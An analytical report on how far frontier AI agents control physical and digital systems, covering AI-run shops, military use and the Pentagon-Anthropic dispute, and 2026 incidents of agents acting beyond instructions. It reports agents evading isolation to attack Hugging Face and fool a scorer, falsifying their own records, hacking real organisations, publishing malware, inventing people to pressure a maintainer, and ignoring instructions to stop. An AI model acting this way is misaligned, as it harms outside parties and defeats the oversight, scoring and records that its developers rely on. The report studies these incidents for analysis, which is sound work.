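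The guidance is non-binding advice and does not measure what plants do. It is some evidence that owners are considering AI for these jobs, because nine agencies would probably not have written it otherwise. But it gives no reason to think that frontier models already run pumps or turbines unsupervised.

### Shops and hired people

Andon Labs, a start-up, lets AI agents run small businesses to find out what goes wrong. In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

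Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Later models with better tools mostly made a profit, but they remained easy to fool. When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. An agent in Anthropic's offices tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

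In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two to hire. Andon Labs remained their legal employer, so Luna could not leave them unpaid.

An agent that can pay people doesn't need a robot. A shop assistant can open a stiff drawer or cap a pen, tasks that many frontier models fail at, and will notice if a box is in the wrong place. A worker who carries out an agent's order isn't directing the agent, so hired labour could in principle give an agent autonomous physical control. But workers can refuse or call the owner, and are more likely to if the order is strange or dangerous. Andon Labs asked for Luna's shop, so it isn't an example of an agent acting independently.

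Andon Labs also tested models with a robot in Butter-Bench, published in October 2025. A model directed a robot vacuum cleaner around an office to fetch butter for somebody. The robot's own software handled the driving, and the model decided where to go, which package probably held the butter and whether the person had taken it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people directing the same robot averaged 95%. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones operate robot arms far better than this result would suggest. Still, the test measures judgment separately from dexterity, and the 2025 models were weak in both.

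### Weapons and the dispute with the Pentagon

Armed forces already use frontier models for advice. During strikes on Iran in early 2026, US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Giving this advice is very different from firing a missile, but how different depends on how carefully people check the advice. For example, an officer who had to review 300 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each.

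In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude became public. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle, saying they might prove critical to national defence, and he supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

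Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the US military himself, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military didn't want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier could forbid such weapons than about whether to build them.

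The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision under a different law. Anthropic was still contesting that ruling in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

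The appeals court's reasoning also depended on reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government produced evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers at one agency. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That fear, like Amodei's worry that Claude would attack the wrong target, is a reason not to depend on the model in combat.

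### Whether Amodei's claim was marketing

If the marketing argument is right, AI companies will exaggerate what their products can do. In this case, the head of one told a very large customer that his product wasn't good enough to run such weapons reliably. He could have refused on moral grounds alone, as he mostly did with surveillance, so he would have had little reason to deny this ability if the model had it.

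Anthropic also lost business over its position, though less than it might seem. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. That is about 0.3% of the annual revenue Anthropic had reached by July. The larger threat was that other military contractors would have to drop Claude. But Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, so Anthropic may have recovered some or all of what it lost. Because Anthropic could not have been sure of this in February, when it faced a hostile administration and a possible ban, its refusal is fairly good evidence that Amodei meant what he said.

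The best evidence on whether Amodei was right comes from outsiders, and it should count for more than his sincerity. METR's time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, and even the best models often fail at simple tasks with robot arms. A weapon that chose correctly 99% of the time would still choose wrongly in about one of every hundred attacks. Amodei's claim fits the METR and robot-arm results, but he made it in February, and models have improved since.

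A weapon can be fully autonomous without being independent. If a commander sends one to destroy any tank in a certain valley, it acts independently only if it chooses to attack something else. If it mistook a tractor for a tank, that would be an error rather than an independent choice, but it could still kill the farmer.

### Weapons software written with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. The group hid its purpose and split the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic closed the accounts it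 could link to the group, and found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

People misused Claude in this case. They chose the goal, supplied the hardware and launched the rocket, while Claude did the programming without knowing who it was working for. The case is evidence that a frontier model can contribute to a physical weapon, but the test failed, so it is unclear how good Claude's contribution was.

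Another case in the same report is closer to delegated control. A group that Anthropic believes were Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it so that a small language model on board could pick targets, including people, and order the explosion without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic did not report that it had flown in combat. The frontier system, Claude, helped build a weapon that the smaller model would control.

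According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that models had become better over the past year at improving software for drones and missiles. Although a cynic might suspect that Anthropic describes its models in whichever way suits it, this claim is compatible with its claim that they are too unreliable to control weapons for the Pentagon. Engineers can test software for months and discard what fails, whereas a model that controls a weapon has to be right at the moment of firing.

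### Whether dangerous uses spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful AI will spread slowly through the uses where mistakes are most dangerous. A better model doesn't change anything until somebody builds a product with it and organisations learn to use it. Where failure could kill people, owners and regulators also demand evidence from real use, which takes years to collect. An operator who goes ahead without that evidence may face accidents, lawsuits and a ban.

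Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it, it missed about two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason for caution about AI in medicine. But hundreds of American hospitals had already installed the program by then, so the example also shows that a dangerous use can spread before anyone has tested it properly.

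The usual reply to their argument is that competition shortens testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another year of tests would prevent $50 million in accident costs but lose a company $30 million in sales. A company that had to pay for all the accidents would wait. If other people bore half the cost, the company would save only $25 million by waiting, so it would launch. The disagreement is therefore largely about who pays for failure, which varies by setting.

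In laboratories and shops, agents got control quickly because their mistakes did little harm. A bad recipe wasted a plate, and a bad price lost a few dollars on a metal cube. Industrial plants and utilities also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since the official advice is to keep language models away from safety decisions, and an operator who ignored it would have to explain any accident. Self-driving cars fit the argument less well. Uber put its test cars on public roads too early, with fatal results, but it later gave up the business, while Waymo, which moved more slowly, has grown.

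Weapons are the hardest case for them. The people who suffer most from a weapon's mistakes are seldom the people who buy it, and a government at war may fear delay more than malfunction. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, competitors were ready to supply the military. By 1 May, Harris and Cho report, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that punishing Anthropic would discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials had a case to argue, since they were asking the court to reconsider, but the incentive they describe is real.

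Even so, competition has so far produced contracts and prototypes more than autonomous weapons. The agreements with other companies don't show that the Pentagon has let a frontier model fire anything, the rocket in Yemen apparently failed, and the Russian drones had reached only simulations and circuit boards. Competitive pressure can lead people to hand over control early, but it doesn't make an unreliable model more accurate.

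## Acting beyond instructions

A frontier AI system that can run a pump is only a tool if it does just what people ask. A malicious operator could use it to flood a street, but the choice would be the operator's. To control physical events on its own, the system would also have to act beyond its instructions. In 2026, agents built on several companies' models took actions on other people's computers that nobody had asked for or approved.

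### Four kinds of unrequested action

People call an agent "rogue" for four quite different kinds of conduct. Suppose residents have told a household agent to cut their heating bill.

| Kind of action | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Mistake about scope | Turn down the neighbours' heating, having taken their thermostat for the residents' |
| Assigned goal, forbidden means | Switch off the boiler, though the residents told it to leave the boiler alone |
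| Goal nobody assigned | Unlock the front door every night, which has nothing to do with the bill |
| Resistance to being stopped | Change its password when a resident tries to shut it down |

A mistake about scope is the weakest evidence of independence, because the agent would have done as asked if it had understood its situation. Clearer instructions would probably prevent it. They would help less in the boiler case, where the agent broke an instruction that was already clear. An agent with a goal of its own could be dangerous whatever its task, and if an agent resists being stopped, people lose the usual remedy for the other three kinds. The kinds can overlap, because an agent may resist being switched off in order to finish its assigned task.

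Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned actions "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The term fits the agent that switches off the boiler, because the agent does what it was asked in a way nobody wanted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It told each agent to use one particular flaw in a target program and said that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

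OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing impossible tasks, rather than to get the answers. Within hours, the agents had found a simpler way to cheat, but they expected the scorer to check for it. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

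The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said that customer data and the service were unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered other companies' systems. OpenAI's technical report describes an outage that agents caused inside the company in early July.

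OpenAI had assigned the agents the goal of passing the test, but they pursued it by forbidden means, and they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. According to the LessWrong version of the same report, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Some of the others may have taken requests from fellow agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, but no human had approved the attack.

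Agents also falsified records of their own actions in at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The falsifications it found were small experiments, and when agents explained their interest in altering records, they wrote about fooling the scorer rather than people. The falsifications are therefore poor evidence that agents resist human control, although an agent that did resist could use the same skill.

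METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took its usual free computing credits, worth about $400,000, but no payment. Its investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

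### Claude models inside real organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It reported the fourth incident in September.

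| Claude model | What it did | What resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Attacked a real target after it couldn't abort its task | Entered outside organisations' systems |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a fictional target's name, in four runs | Took user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public site | Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database |
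| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In each test, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model also misjudged what was in scope, then corrected its mistake and stopped. However, it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

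Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less believable, the model behaved much as before until the evidence that the environment was real became unambiguous. Persisting in a mistake despite so much contrary evidence is close to pursuing a goal by forbidden means.

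The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task and couldn't, which is almost the opposite of resisting being stopped. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in depth, but it found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had a goal beyond its assigned exercise.

### Other companies and smaller incidents

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists two more intrusions. In May a Gemini model reached the internet from a misconfigured test and entered three real companies' systems. In June an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Gemini case resembles Claude's mistakes about scope. Tribune Online doesn't give the OpenAI agent's instructions, so that case could be a mistake or the use of forbidden means.

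In October the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find official answers to non-existent problems from Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, a deliberately impossible task, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for confidential information. Some posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again, and after a further block they looked for other routes. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm. The agents came close to resisting being stopped, but the experimenters had ordered them to keep going.

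Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports two cases from everyday use. Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private Signal messages, although the employee didn't remember giving it access. Meta called such cases isolated. An earlier Meta model, Muse Spark, had exposed weak access controls during a test. At the security company NewCore, two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into staff accounts. One bot's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. The attempts failed, but ignoring a repeated instruction is a mild form of resistance. NewCore sells protection against AI agents, so it gains from publicising the problem.

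On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent sample tasks on random websites and carry them out. The rules banned purchases and new accounts but didn't mention submitting forms, according to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*. Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* reports that the model also submitted 20 American visa applications. Claude chose these tasks itself, but only because Anthropic had asked it to, so the submissions are better described as mistakes about the scope of its instructions.

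The best candidate for an AI agent having a goal nobody assigned it is a case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that an agent whose working context had been reset wrote programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training the model to resist hidden malicious instructions, but wasn't sure. One unused set of programs is weak evidence that the agent had a goal of its own.

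### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI also found agents exceeding their task. In July it gave seven models a simulated network to attack and ran the challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

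In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs too.

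A further review in October makes an innocent mistake less likely. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 continued even when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it could do harm and went ahead. AISI had set the goal, but the model pursued it by means that no tester had approved.

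AISI also tested for this danger entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which put harmful code into software that other people rely on, against simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Kumari reports that AISI noted other models had also carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests, so the behaviour isn't limited to Mythos 5.

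OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful unapproved actions in ordinary browsing and office work. Socket describes a simulation in which Astra triggered 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, while Sol triggered 73. At Astra's rate of about one warning per 1,600 tasks, an agent that did 100 such tasks a day would trigger one about every 16 days. That would be far too often for an agent running a chemical plant, though it is rare for an office assistant.

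### Whether any of the effects were physical

The reported effects were on computers, accounts and data. None of the agents is known to have moved a machine, opened a valve or cut off power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers these events a serious loss of control but said that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace".

The false murder tip came closest to affecting the physical world, because it could have sent detectives to question an innocent person, but it went to a spam folder. IBTimes UK reports that investigators and the companies traced November failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The failures had led to speculation that a superintelligent AI was responsible.

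The agents caused no physical effects partly because of which organisations they reached. Opus 4.7 chose its target because of a name. If that name had belonged to a small water company with controllers connected to the internet, the same mistake could have led it to real equipment. It would still have needed to know enough about the plant to produce a particular effect.

### Who made the incidents public

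If companies disclose these incidents to show how powerful their models are, they should usually be the first to announce them, and the details should impress customers.

| Incident | Likeliest kind | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Forbidden means | The victim |
| Claude models in real organisations | Mostly mistakes about scope | Anthropic |
| Claude and GPT agents in AISI's test | Forbidden means | A government institute |
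| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | Unclear | Not stated by Tribune Online |
| Gemini in three companies | Mistake about scope | Not stated by Tribune Online |
| Gemini agents at Epoch AI | Forbidden means | The researchers and the victim |
| Muse and private messages | Unclear | The press |
| Grok Bot at NewCore | Forbidden means | The affected company |
| Claude's false murder tip | Mistake about scope | Anthropic and the police |
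| OpenAI agent's email programs | Possibly a goal nobody assigned | OpenAI |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack and admitted its role on 21 July. By then, keeping quiet would have been risky, so the admission is a poor example of planned publicity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI later asked METR and the research organisation Redwood to investigate.

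The attack led to a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A dozen states are suing OpenAI over its safety measures, and California's complaint cites the attack. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

Anthropic's first disclosure fits the theory better. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything, so it might have been able to stay silent. It also compared itself favourably with OpenAI and pointed out that its newest model had stopped by itself. But it admitted that Claude had got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which does little to make the model look impressive. In September it withdrew its more favourable explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and said that its models had reasoned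 with bias and acted recklessly. A company staging a display of power would have little reason to make that correction weeks before selling shares.

The murder tip is even worse publicity for Anthropic. The company took 72 days to discover it, and the police called the delay in reporting it unacceptable. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic also decided to cut off internet access in all its internal tests until it confirmed that its safeguards worked.

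Anthropic still completed a record share sale, so investors evidently tolerated the disclosures. A company can also use a rival's embarrassment. In September, Amodei cited OpenAI's incident when he warned that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His forecast deserves more suspicion than the record of what happened in July, which Hugging Face and METR also examined.

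### Loss of control or ordinary failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February assessment by more than 100 experts, defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

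The summer's incidents came later, but they don't meet that definition, because the runs ended or people stopped them. In September, a United Nations scientific panel used a looser definition, a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face attack comes much closer to meeting it, since OpenAI didn't notice for days and agents kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face had shut them out.

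Sceptics see these incidents as ordinary security failures. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them open internet access and removed the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes the Claude incidents to misconfiguration and says no model had decided to break out. The sceptics have a strong case about prevention, since Anthropic itself believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

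But an open connection only explains how an agent reached a stranger's computer, not why it attacked. Anthropic investigated the cause by replaying AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, Kumari reports. The setting was similar for all four, so the difference must come largely from the models. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face incident, calling it as much a failure of alignment (how well a model follows its developers' intentions) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

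METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Newer models may behave better. In a simulation based on the malicious software incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later Claude models did so about 30% of the time. The later models did so only after correctly describing the setting as simulated, so they might be more careful with a real target. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as simulated.
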